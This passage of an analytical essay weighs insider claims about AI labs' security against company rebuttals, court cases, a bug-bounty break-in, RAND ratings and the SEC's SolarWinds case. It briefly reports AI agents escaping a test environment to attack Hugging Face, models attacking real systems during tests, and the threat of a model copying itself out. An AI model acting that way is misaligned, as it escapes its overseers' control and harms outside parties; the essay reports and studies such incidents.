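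He did not publish the memo, so it could not have attracted investors, and he says he received an official warning for it. If he decided to start a fund only after he left, that plan cannot have influenced what he wrote the year before. In that case, the size of his later fortune is almost irrelevant to whether OpenAI's security was poor in 2023.

Some former colleagues suspected that he had started preparing the essays and the fund while still at OpenAI, because both followed his dismissal so quickly. Goldman reports this as speculation. Even if it is true, his plans could have influenced the memo only if he made them before writing it. It is also unclear how the memo would have helped the fund, since someone who owns shares in a chip maker profits when AI companies buy more chips, whether or not one of those companies guards its secrets well.

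Money could more easily have influenced how he later told the story. The public learned most of the details from his interview with Patel, which accompanied the launch of the fund. By then he could benefit from appearing to have seen the danger before others. His 2024 description of the memo therefore warrants more caution than the memo itself.

### Claims that fear hides and claims that size produces

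Fear stops insiders from making some true claims public, probably most often the best-documented ones. A security engineer who shows a reporter an access log has taken a confidential record out of the company. If only six people could open that log, the company can quickly find the source. A researcher who says that "everyone knew" security was bad is much safer, because that claim reveals no secret and could have come from any of hundreds of people, but it is also much less useful.

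A large workforce produces some false claims even when nobody lies. Among thousands of employees, a few will misread a permissions page, mistake a test copy for the real model or hear about a flaw without learning that it has been fixed. Most will ask a colleague and learn of their mistake, but if a few talk to journalists instead, a company with good security can still face several sincere accusations of carelessness.

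These effects do not cancel out neatly, because the public may hear a mistaken claim about one system and never hear an accurate claim about another. One can therefore learn little from the number of accusations without also knowing how many people could have made them and what they stood to lose by speaking.

The details in insiders' claims are more informative than the number of claims. Someone who has only heard a rumour will usually struggle to supply a date, the name of the system and the steps needed to reach the file. But people making accurate claims also leave out details because of contracts or fear. A vague public statement may therefore be worth following up in private, where a lawyer or an investigator with the right authority can ask for the missing details.

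### What silence at other companies means

OpenAI's history is a good reason not to treat employees' silence as a sign of good security. In 2023 its employees said almost nothing publicly about weak security, although they knew of the forum intrusion and Aschenbrenner says he was warning the board. A count of public complaints that year would have shown little difference between OpenAI and its competitors.

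In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms. He said the company was removing them from its standard agreements and that people who had signed them were free to say so. These terms covered only some people who left with severance pay, so they cannot explain why others kept quiet.

Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, and the former member of its security team who warned about the theft of weights both criticised the industry in public. The lack of a specific allegation about Anthropic's defences is therefore a little more informative than it would be at a company whose former employees never discuss its work. It is still weak evidence, because Coxon worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, and might not have known who could copy the finished weights.

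Silence from insiders would be more reassuring if several security engineers had left a company, were allowed by their contracts to talk, and had made no serious complaint when a reporter asked each of them. Even then, they could only report what they had noticed. A company that monitors its systems badly will detect fewer intrusions, so its employees will have fewer to report.

### Questions to ask about a speaker

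1. When did the speaker first make the claim, and is there a dated copy?
2. What did they stand to gain or lose on that date, as opposed to the date of the interview?
3. Would the suspected motive lead someone to make this particular claim, or only to criticise the company in general?
4. Which contracts still bind them, and could those explain the missing details?
5. Has the claim become stronger since they found a new employer, a political cause or investors?
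6. Have they admitted anything that weakens their own case?
7. If the company dismissed them, what happened to colleagues who did the same thing but had not criticised it?

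## What a company's rebuttal denies and what it concedes

A company's reply may address only part of an accusation, though readers often take it as an answer to the whole. Lawyers and press officers may have chosen the wording carefully. Readers can find what the reply leaves open by assuming that every word of it is true and asking which parts of the allegation could still be true.

Suppose an engineer says that any employee could copy her company's model weights, that managers knew, and that the company fired her for complaining. The replies below are invented, but companies often give similar ones.

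| Type of reply | Example | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Denying the fact | "No employee could copy the weights without approval." | The company dismissed her for complaining, even though she was mistaken |
| Denying the motive | "We dismissed her for sharing files." | The weights were exposed and managers knew |
| Narrowing the scope | "Our newest model was never on that server." | Employees could copy the older models |
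| Questioning the evidence | "She never worked in security." | All of it, though her word counts for less |
| Pointing to effort or spending | "We invest heavily in security." | All of it |
| Pointing to later improvement | "Only five people have access today." | All of it, at the time she describes |
| Declining to comment | "We do not discuss security matters." | All of it |

A flat denial of what the whistleblower alleges is the most useful reply because evidence could prove it wrong. Hardly any evidence could refute a company's claim that it invests heavily in security.

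### Reasons for a dismissal

In July 2024 Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation", The Star reported. OpenAI therefore accepts that he raised concerns, but Bourgeois did not say whether they were justified.

Most readers would take Bourgeois to mean that the security memo played no part in the dismissal, but her words can also be read more narrowly. By Aschenbrenner's own account, the memo only made the penalty for the alleged leak heavier. A company lawyer could accept that and still maintain that the leak "led to" the dismissal. It would have been better to ask OpenAI whether it would have fired him for the leak if he had never written the memo.

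Bourgeois added that OpenAI disagreed with "many of the claims he has since made". By saying "many", she allowed that some of the claims were right, and "since" limits the disagreement to what he said after leaving, which excludes the memo. The longer version of her statement mentions his descriptions of the company's security, but the only specific point she disputed was the timing of one incident.

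OpenAI used similar words on 9 October 2026, after dismissing Korbak, Wang and Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". But the same act could be both speaking out and mishandling information, for example if Korbak told METR something about the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI wanted to keep private.

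The word "clear" is the easiest part of OpenAI's statement to check. The researchers say OpenAI was still developing the policies that applied to Korbak's work, and a dated copy of them would show who is right. OpenAI's other explanation, that its work requires "a high degree of trust", adds no facts.

OpenAI also said that day that it had never dismissed any employee for raising concerns. This claim is bolder than the one about Aschenbrenner because a single contrary case would refute it. Outsiders would struggle to find one, since companies keep most dismissals private and "for raising concerns" can be read as narrowly as "led to".

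### OpenAI's answer to Reuters

Before publishing its investigation in November 2026, Reuters asked OpenAI about the employees' warnings and their view that managers had not acted on them. In the version AsiaOne carried, spokesperson Elana Widmann says OpenAI is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and therefore invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. She does not dispute the warnings or say what managers did about them.

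The first half of that answer arguably helps the critics, because lax controls matter more at a company that many people are trying to steal from. In the second half, the company gives no amount or period for its spending and does not say what the money protects.

Widmann also said that OpenAI's recent actions "show that programme doing its job". She may have meant the company's discovery of a recording device in an executive conference room, which was a success. But according to a court filing, the engineer accused of planting the device had also used an internal AI tool to look up which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. If that is true, an engineer could learn a good deal about executives' plans. Reuters's sources had complained about this kind of broad access.

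OpenAI was more specific about its code. It said the shared repository did not contain all of the company's code, which doesn't contradict the sources, who had said only that it held most of it. OpenAI also said that "much" of its most sensitive work was elsewhere, which leaves open that some of it was in the shared repository. Its statement that the repository does not contain the weights is much stronger, because a search for a specific asset in a specific place could prove it false. That claim deserves more belief than the rest of the reply, at least for the period when OpenAI made it.

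EconoTimes reports that OpenAI also said its internal tools now receive regular reviews. The word "now" suggests that they previously did not, which is what Reuters's sources said. A press officer may have used the word loosely, but if the tools had always received such reviews, OpenAI would probably have said so.

In the reply Reuters printed, which may not be complete, OpenAI did not deny that the board had been warned. This makes the warnings a little more likely. OpenAI corrected Reuters on the contents of the repository, so someone there had evidently gone through the allegations in detail. If nobody had ever warned the board, OpenAI could easily have said so, to its advantage. The omission would mean much less from a company that had declined to comment on anything.

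In September, OpenAI made a more testable claim about its efforts, saying that it acts promptly on the problems people report. It was responding in a dispute, summarised by The Straits Times, in which outside researchers had found several security flaws at OpenAI and the company at first dismissed them. The dates when each flaw was reported and fixed would show whether OpenAI acted promptly.

### Anthropic's objection to RAND's assessments

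On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said RAND had made them without access to Anthropic's internal systems.

This is a fair objection to the evidence. Without access, an assessor may miss a serious flaw or a good defence that the company keeps secret, so the true level could be higher or lower than the rating. In Faisal's account, Anthropic does not say what level it believes it has reached. Anthropic controls access to its own systems, so it would be useful to know whether RAND asked for access and Anthropic refused.

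Anthropic had already conceded much of the point. Its August 2026 risk report has an appendix on the security of model weights. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic designed its current protections, called ASL-3, to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic treats sophisticated insiders as "out of scope", along with state attackers who chain together zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker. It wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, could reliably stop such attackers.

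Anthropic had full access to its own systems when it wrote that, so RAND's lack of access hardly matters to the question of whether a capable state could steal Anthropic's weights. The remaining disagreement is about whether Anthropic fully meets SL3, and both sides may be right. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop an employee with access, whereas Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers only what the company calls basic insider risk. A company could therefore fully meet ASL-3 and still fall a little short of SL3.

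The claim about other developers is weaker, because Anthropic has no more access to the internal systems of OpenAI or Google than RAND had to Anthropic's. The claim may well be correct, but it is open to the same objection Anthropic raised against RAND.

Companies can also narrow a promise long before anyone accuses them of breaking it. In its log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a "minor revision" of 14 May 2025 to a footnote. The footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats the ASL-3 standard covers. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. From that day, Anthropic could truthfully say that it met the standard even if an employee recruited by a foreign government through fairly ordinary means could have taken the weights. Readers therefore need the definition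 in force on a given date to understand a company's claim that it "meets" its own standard.

Anthropic seems to consider the excluded threats important. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the company's February 2026 policy recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including chief executives, and names SL4.

The August appendix lists ten controls on the weights. They include the limits on outgoing data and the two-person approval already in place in 2025, along with hardware security keys and a rule that makes holders of powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour. Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten, and ai.rud.is points out that readers cannot tell which six. The list is good evidence that the controls exist in some form, but not that any particular control covers every copy of the weights. Anthropic also expects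 protecting the weights to get harder, because it is adding computing sites run by providers whose security varies, and because thieves will have more reason to steal the weights as the company closes off other ways of copying a model's abilities.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) deals with two different dangers to the weights, so quotations from it need some care. Its contents list also puts "Model weight security" among the measures that restrain the company's own AI models. The report says there that catastrophic harm from certain irreversible threats, including a model copying itself out of the company, is "likely to be mitigated". That statement does not address the claim that a spy could take the weights.

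Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a different part of the August report for METR, also without access, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied entirely on Anthropic's own text. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but they say it removed nothing and their conclusions did not change. METR expects different terms in future. If lack of access is a reason to discount RAND's rating, it is also a reason to discount any reassurance from METR's review.

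### Admissions that leave something out

A company's admission is usually more credible than its denial, since a company rarely gains by inventing its own failures. But the company still chooses which failures to describe and how. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose, but adds that this credit assumes Anthropic is not silently omitting the worst.

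The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one of these disclosures. A few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, and used models they weren't authorized to use. Anthropic reported that it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but it learned of it from an outside tip, after the route had been open for several weeks. The 90 minutes is a good measure of how fast the company reacts, but its exposure depends on how long the route was open. Anthropic also flatly denied that anyone took model weights, though the value of that denial depends on how good its access logs were during those weeks.

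In its risk report on the Mythos Preview model, Anthropic conceded "errors in our training, monitoring, evaluation, and security processes" but disputed their importance. It did not believe they posed "significant safety risks for a model at this capability level", though it thought such standards would be "insufficient for more capable future models". The reassurance applies to one model, and Anthropic has since built stronger ones, so a reader needs to know when it corrected the errors.

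Anthropic was blunter about its models' attacks on real computer systems during tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to "a failure of operational security", though this was a failure to contain models, not to stop thieves.

A follow-up letter from US Representative Greg Casar's office shows how to read such an admission. Casar used the dates in Anthropic's reply to his questions to work out that the earliest incident, in April 2026, had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar concluded that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. His conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence, since a later routine check might have found them, but Anthropic could have answered by describing such a check.

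### New security measures as a reply

Companies also respond by changing what they do. The largest example is OpenAI's reported transfer of a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026. In November, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to attack its defences. Four days later it announced similar work with another firm, Hacktron. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026) says this work covers the links between OpenAI's systems and outside services. OpenAI also raised its rewards for reporting flaws, to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical ones, according to Ticong (2026) in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*.

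Well-defended companies also hire outside attackers and pay for bug reports, and they have to keep improving because attackers do, so these measures aren't necessarily an admission of poor security. If observers treated every repair as proof of earlier negligence, companies would have a reason to delay repairs. US courts generally refuse to let plaintiffs use later repairs as proof of negligence, partly for that reason.

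A company doesn't normally need a quarter of its engineers for routine maintenance, so the August security sprint suggests that OpenAI had found a serious problem. The sprint came just after the Hugging Face attack in July, so the problem may have been how to contain OpenAI's own models. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI had accepted the older complaints about research notes and shared code. The size of the effort is also uncertain, because the engineers may have spent anywhere from three days to three months on it.

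The choice of Hacktron is more telling because the small Indian firm had already broken into OpenAI, as CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports. By hiring the firm, OpenAI showed that it took the break-in seriously. If the connections Hacktron is now testing include the route it used, OpenAI would come close to admitting a specific weakness.

The November announcements were also promises. OpenAI announced the sprint with Cathedral without giving a starting date. Cathedral's chief executive praised OpenAI for "setting an important example", but he is a partner in the project and was describing work his researchers had not yet done. A list of the flaws they find, with the dates on which OpenAI fixes them, would be much better evidence.

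### Good reasons to say little

An honest company may have good reasons for a short reply. Opponents in a lawsuit can quote anything its spokesperson says, and an early statement may prove wrong once the investigation ends. Publicly explaining why it dismissed someone can also harm that person's career and invite a defamation claim. This justifies some of OpenAI's silence about Korbak, Wang and Balesni, though less of it now that the three have published their own accounts. OpenAI could offer to release its findings if they agreed.

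Vague allegations also tend to get vague replies, because a spokesperson can't easily deny a flaw without knowing which system had it. Gladstone's account of two undated flaws at OpenAI got such a reply.

"Did not immediately respond" may also mean only that the reporter's email arrived late in the day, close to the deadline. Faisal reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately answered Reuters about the Financial Times article, although Anthropic had replied to the Financial Times itself.

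The strongest reason for a company to withhold security details is that they can help attackers. A network diagram would be useful to a thief, and so would the caveats that Anthropic blacked out. But if a company has fully closed a flaw, it can usually say, without helping anyone break in, how long the flaw was open and whether it exposed the weights.

A company can also show an outsider what it hides from the public. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) said it had removed text that would increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". It gave METR the full text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. If a company says that security prevents it from answering an insider's claim, it can give an outsider the relevant logs and let them publish a conclusion.

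## Comparing insider claims with outside evidence

Insiders and company spokespeople both want to influence how the public sees a developer's security. Prosecutors, outside hackers and independent reviewers have their own interests too, but they did not make the original accusations, and some of them have seen records that journalists cannot get. Their evidence is most useful for checking a specific claim, such as Saunders's statement that hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4. Proof of some other weakness at OpenAI may have no bearing on that claim.

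### The recorder at OpenAI

According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco on 30 September 2026. OpenAI concluded that someone had hidden the recorder there about two days earlier, wrapped in toilet paper. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. He worked on the product team, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). He did not enter a plea at his first court appearance, and the charge remains unproven.

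Prosecutors charged Alfozan with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, so they do not have to show that the recorder captured anything. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI copied the memory card but could not recover or decrypt any files. The Justice Department described the contents as encrypted, whereas the FBI agent on the case wrote only that they "may have been". A guilty verdict might therefore leave open whether any secrets were taken from OpenAI.

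The chatbot records are stronger evidence against Alfozan than the camera footage. Cameras elsewhere in the office placed him near the room on ten days in September, but he worked for the company, and that figure means little unless we know how often his colleagues walked past. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports that an account associated with his wife submitted questions about the recorder on 27 and 28 September, and that these included its unique hardware address. Staff had not yet found the device, so whoever typed the questions had probably handled it. Prosecutors say the account shared several identifiers with Alfozan's own. They also say that OpenAI's security staff found a second, similar recorder in a bag with his wallet and identity card.

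No published footage shows anyone planting the recorder. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* describes images from 5 October as showing Alfozan planting it, but staff had found the device five days earlier. OpenAI had no camera in the room when the recorder was planted. It had installed one by 5 October, and that camera filmed a man the FBI identifies as Alfozan looking behind the television.

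### What the court filings reveal about OpenAI's controls

Only executives and their assistants could reserve the conference room, and prosecutors say Alfozan had no authority to enter it. Someone still got in and had enough time to hide a recorder, which points to a gap in physical security, whoever did it. The visit on 5 October is weaker evidence of a gap, since OpenAI was watching the room by then and may have wanted the culprit to come back.

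Between mid-August and mid-September, Alfozan had also allegedly asked one of OpenAI's internal AI tools about room sizes, calendars, and where executives and outside partners usually met. Most office workers need to find meeting rooms, so OpenAI could hardly have hidden all of this information from its engineers. But a month of such questions from someone on the product team might have looked odd to anyone who read them together. RAND's SL3 measures include monitoring for unusual staff behaviour, and an alert dated before 30 September would suggest that OpenAI had such monitoring. OpenAI did not immediately answer when Gioino asked whether it had received an alert.

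OpenAI found the recorder within about two days. The company deserves credit if a routine search of executive rooms turned it up, since many offices do not run such searches. But if someone just happened to look behind the television, OpenAI was lucky, and the next recorder might go unnoticed for months.

An allegation from November is more about ordinary access controls. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, reports that prosecutors accuse Alfozan of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential files. The headline presents the recording of meetings as fact, but nobody has yet shown that it happened. If the allegation is true, an engineer was able to move at least some files from OpenAI to a private account. How serious that was would depend on which files he moved and whether OpenAI's systems detected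 the transfer.

In October OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken "model weights, source code, or customer data". That list does not include research notes, product plans or business documents, so the statement and the Dropbox allegation could both be correct. The statement still distinguishes this case from the claim that engineers could steal a finished model, though the FBI was still investigating when OpenAI made the statement.

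### Whether a foreign government was involved

Prosecutors say Alfozan had extensive contact with Saudi officials, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). They say a member of the royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia, and that he allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares vested. They also say a Saudi military official paid for his wife and son to fly out after the arrest.

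His lawyers said he had bought one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia more than two weeks before the alleged installation because the family planned to spend his parental leave there. He was also about to be interviewed for US citizenship. *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026) reports that prosecutors had not said what he might have wanted the recordings for. A man hoping for a senior job in Riyadh might collect his employer's plans on his own initiative, and his messages might look much like those of someone acting on instructions.

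On 24 November, Judge Alex Tse allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Tse was ruling on bail and did not decide whether Alfozan was guilty. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). That wording is the defence's, and "new" does not rule out evidence the government may already have had. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was continuing. The next day they asked the court to return him to custody, and KQED reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December.

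For now, the case supports the claim that OpenAI faced a serious insider threat, if the allegations are true. It provides little evidence that foreign governments were stealing OpenAI's research.

### Linwei Ding's theft from Google

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* had announced four trade secret charges in March 2024, accusing him of taking Google's AI technology while secretly working for two Chinese companies. Prosecutors later added the espionage charges.

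The 2024 indictment of Ding is unusually detailed about Google's security controls. Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year, starting in May 2022. To avoid immediate detection, he first copied their contents into a note-taking program on his work laptop and saved the notes as new documents. Google discovered the uploads only at the end of 2023. That December, a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to a Google building so that he seemed to be at work while he was in China.

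Ding's conviction is the best public proof that an employee can take AI secrets in bulk from a frontier developer. The files he took mainly concerned the chips and software that Google uses to train and run large models, and did not include a finished model. Copying 500 documents over a year might never trigger a limit on outgoing data that would stop someone copying several terabytes of weights, so Google could have been guarding its weights well throughout.

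US law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, so prosecutors had to prove that Google did. The verdict therefore does not show that Google was careless, since a company can take reasonable measures and still lose its secrets to a patient employee. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government asked for it, so the verdict alone does not prove that China runs agents inside AI companies.

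A theft from Google has less clear implications for OpenAI. Google has defended itself against state hackers since at least 2010 and owns Mandiant, one of the best-known companies that investigate break-ins. If an insider could take files there for a year, a much younger company probably had similar trouble in 2022 and 2023. But Google also employs many more people, which makes it more likely that at least one of them is a thief. Prosecutions also reveal only the thieves who get caught, so the Google case may partly reflect better records and more willingness to call the FBI, which OpenAI did not call about the forum intrusion in 2023.

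### A break-in by invited researchers

CBS News reported in September 2026 that the security firm Hacktron had used an Anthropic model to help it break into OpenAI, under a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. The researchers took over an employee's account and reached the shared code repository, but stopped without reading the code.

Hacktron independently reached the repository that Reuters's five sources had described, which is the closest outside match for anything the insiders alleged. It did not confirm how much the account could open, and no one has reported that it came close to reaching the model weights.

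CBS News' headline credits the hack to "3 guys". RAND expects a company at SL3 to hold off ten professionals for several months, so if three people reached the repository in a few weeks, OpenAI was not protecting it at SL3 at the time. A leading intelligence service could presumably have reached it too. Knowing how long the hack took and what it cost would show how far below SL3 the defences were.

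Hacktron had reasons to play up its success, since a break-in at OpenAI is excellent publicity for a small security firm and OpenAI later gave it work. However, a company can usually reproduce a reported bug before paying for it, so a bug report leaves less room for exaggeration than an anonymous interview does. Researchers also rarely publish their failures, so many other teams may have tried to break in and failed. That would suggest OpenAI was a hard target, though a thief would still need only one way in.

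The Straits Times reported that OpenAI initially dismissed several flaws that outside researchers had found. This bears on the claim that managers ignored employees' warnings, because it suggests that the company could misjudge a correct report even when the sender had no quarrel with management. But programmes that pay for reports of flaws attract many mistaken ones, and a tired reviewer may reject a good report without any executive hearing of it. The share of valid reports that OpenAI initially rejected would show whether these were isolated errors.

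### The ratings reported in December 2026

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. That rating is below SL4, the first level meant to stop state agencies, and it supports the insiders who said their companies could not keep out a determined state. Anthropic has said much the same about itself in its risk report.

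For claims about employees, it matters most whether a company meets SL3 or falls just short of it. A company that fully meets SL3 should be able to stop an engineer acting alone. If a company falls slightly short, the missing measure might be the one that would have caught the engineer, or it might be unrelated. The ratings therefore provide little support for Saunders's claim about GPT-4 unless the reviewers say which requirements OpenAI had not met.

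Anthropic says RAND assessed the company without access to its internal systems. RAND devised the scale and presumably knows how to apply it, but reviewers without such access have to rely on public documents, interviews and inference. If they used press reports about weak security, or interviewed the same former employees as the reporters did, then the rating is partly based on the insiders' claims and does not fully corroborate them. A list of the reviewers' sources would show whether this happened. The rating for OpenAI needs the same check.

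The ratings only describe the companies in late 2026, after OpenAI had moved many engineers to security work and restricted access to some projects. A company that only just reaches SL3 after such an effort was probably no better protected in 2023, which gives Aschenbrenner's memo some support. This reasoning is not very strong, though, because developers now keep their models in more places and face more capable attackers, so a company's rating can fall even while it adds defences.

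### Agents that escaped from a test

Keeping out a spy differs a good deal from containing a company's own models, which OpenAI failed to do in July 2026 when its agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents began inside OpenAI, on computers it had given them and with permission to run programs there. A foreign intelligence service would first have to get in, or recruit someone already there. It would then have to find the weights, read them and copy several terabytes without setting off an alarm. The agents' escape does not show that any of the defences against those later steps would have failed.

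The incident is better evidence about monitoring, though a company may monitor the machines that hold its model weights far more closely than its test machines.

### When an incident follows a warning

At a large developer, some security incident will follow almost any warning, so a later break-in does not prove that the person who predicted it was right, though people tend to treat it as proof. Suppose a company has an average of four publicly known security incidents a year, at random times. The chance of at least one in the six months after any given date is about 86 per cent, so an employee who sent a warning on a random day would usually seem to have foreseen an incident.

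Connecting a warning to an incident requires knowing that the warning described a particular weakness, that the weakness was still open at the time of the incident, and that the intruder used it. The Alfozan case cannot be connected to employees' complaints about access to code, because the recorder had nothing to do with the repository. Aschenbrenner's memo cannot be tested until someone publishes it.

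Hacktron's break-in comes closer to supporting the employees' warning, but it involved two weaknesses. One let the researchers take over an account. The employees had warned about the other, the breadth of the repository, which affected how much the researchers could have read once inside. The employees can fairly say that this breadth would have made a real theft worse, but not that it let the researchers in.

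Likewise, a year without a known incident does not show that a warning was mistaken. A flaw can go unused for years, or a spy may exploit it without leaving a trace.

| Insider claim | Outside evidence | How strongly it supports the claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees can take research secrets from a frontier developer | Ding's conviction | Strongly for Google in 2022 and 2023; moderately for its rivals | Whether current monitoring would catch the same method |
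| One OpenAI account could open far more code than its holder needed | Hacktron reached the shared repository through an employee's account | Moderately, for 2026 | How many projects the account could open |
| OpenAI had a dishonest insider who wanted its secrets | The charge against Alfozan | Moderately, but the charge is unproven | Who planted the recorder, why, and whether it captured anything |
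| Hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | Ratings at or just below SL3 | Very weakly | Which flaws existed before June 2024 and who could use them |
| OpenAI's managers ignored correct warnings | OpenAI at first dismissed flaws that outsiders had found | Weakly | Who rejected the reports, and how managers treated those from staff |
| A capable state could steal a leading model's weights | The ratings, and Anthropic's own risk report | Strongly | How much the operation would cost and whether the company would notice |
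| A foreign state has already stolen OpenAI's weights | None of the court cases, the break-in or the ratings identifies such a theft | Not at all | Whether anyone has searched records that go back far enough |

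## How internal warnings fared as evidence in the SEC's case against SolarWinds

Outsiders can rarely read the messages behind an insider's claim and almost never get to question the people who wrote them, but the parties to a lawsuit can do both. The case against SolarWinds, a Texas company that sells software for managing computer networks, was probably the fullest test of employees' security warnings in a US court. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, quoted the warnings as evidence of fraud. A judge dismissed most of its claims in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in 2025 before any court had decided whether the warnings were right.

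### The intrusion and the complaint

In December 2020 SolarWinds disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, its main product. It estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed the updates. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. The service used the access it gained through the updates to spy on federal agencies and companies, and it also exploited a flaw that a Microsoft engineer had warned about.

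The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, on 30 October 2023, alleging fraud and failures of internal controls (SEC, *SolarWinds Corporation and Timothy G. Brown*, 2023). To prove fraud, the SEC had to show that the company had misled investors about its security, not just that the security was bad.

The SEC compared what employees wrote privately with what the company told the public. It mainly targeted the Security Statement, a page for customers on SolarWinds' website. SolarWinds claimed there that it followed a government cybersecurity framework, built its software by a secure process, monitored its network, enforced strong passwords, and gave employees only the access they needed for their jobs.

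The SEC's *Complaint* contrasted these promises with internal emails, messages and presentations. Most of the quotations are alarming, but each omits something readers need to know.

| Date | Author | What the author wrote | What the words leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A network engineer, in a presentation that reached Brown | Remote access was "not very secure", and an intruder could "basically do whatever without us detecting it" | Which systems an intruder could reach, and whether anyone fixed the problem |
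| October 2018 | Brown, in a presentation | Security left critical assets "in a very vulnerable state" | Which assets, and vulnerable to whom |
| 2019 | Brown, in a presentation | Access to critical systems and data was "inappropriate" | How many people had too much access |
| June 2020 | Brown, while investigating an attack on a customer | "our backends are not that resilient" | Which systems Brown meant |
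| September 2020 | Staff, in a document shared with Brown | New security issues had "outstripped the capacity of Engineering teams to resolve" them | How serious the issues were, and how long the backlog lasted |
| November 2020 | A security manager, in a private message | "We're so far from being a security minded company" | What prompted the remark |

The engineer's warning is the most useful of these because it describes a weakness that someone could check. It concerned the company's virtual private network (VPN), which let staff connect from outside the office, even on devices that SolarWinds did not manage. The SEC alleged that the hackers used stolen logins to enter through the VPN from January 2019. If so, they used a weakness that the engineer had described months earlier and that was still open. Few warnings can be connected so closely to an incident. But SolarWinds said in May 2021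 that it had not established exactly how the hackers first got in, and the SEC never had to prove its version at trial.

The complaint also cited a 2019 warning from an outside researcher, who told SolarWinds that the password to a server it used to distribute software, "solarwinds123", was publicly available online. This seemed to contradict the company's promise of strong passwords, but it was one password on one server, and the SEC needed to show that the problem was common.

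When the SEC announced the case, its enforcement director, Gurbir Grewal, said that SolarWinds and Brown had ignored "repeated red flags" for years, Fortune (2023) reported. Brown's lawyer replied that Brown had done the job with diligence and integrity, and promised to correct inaccuracies in the complaint.

Brown wrote several of the warnings, so "ignored" is an odd word for what Brown did. Security chiefs often describe weaknesses to colleagues to get the money or authority to fix them. The SEC's stronger point was that Brown knew about the weaknesses and still let customers read a page that described the company's defences as sound.

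### Judge Engelmayer's ruling

SolarWinds and Brown asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether they would amount to a violation of the law. Judge Paul Engelmayer, of the federal court in Manhattan, ruled on their request on 18 July 2024. His decision dealt with the SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024), which covered October 2018 to January 2021.

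| What the SEC challenged | Outcome | Engelmayer's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Security Statement's promises about access and passwords | Survived, against both SolarWinds and Brown | The SEC had described detailed internal evidence that the promises were false, and security mattered greatly to the company's customers |
| The Security Statement's other promises | Went forward with the rest | He did not need to decide whether each would support a claim by itself |
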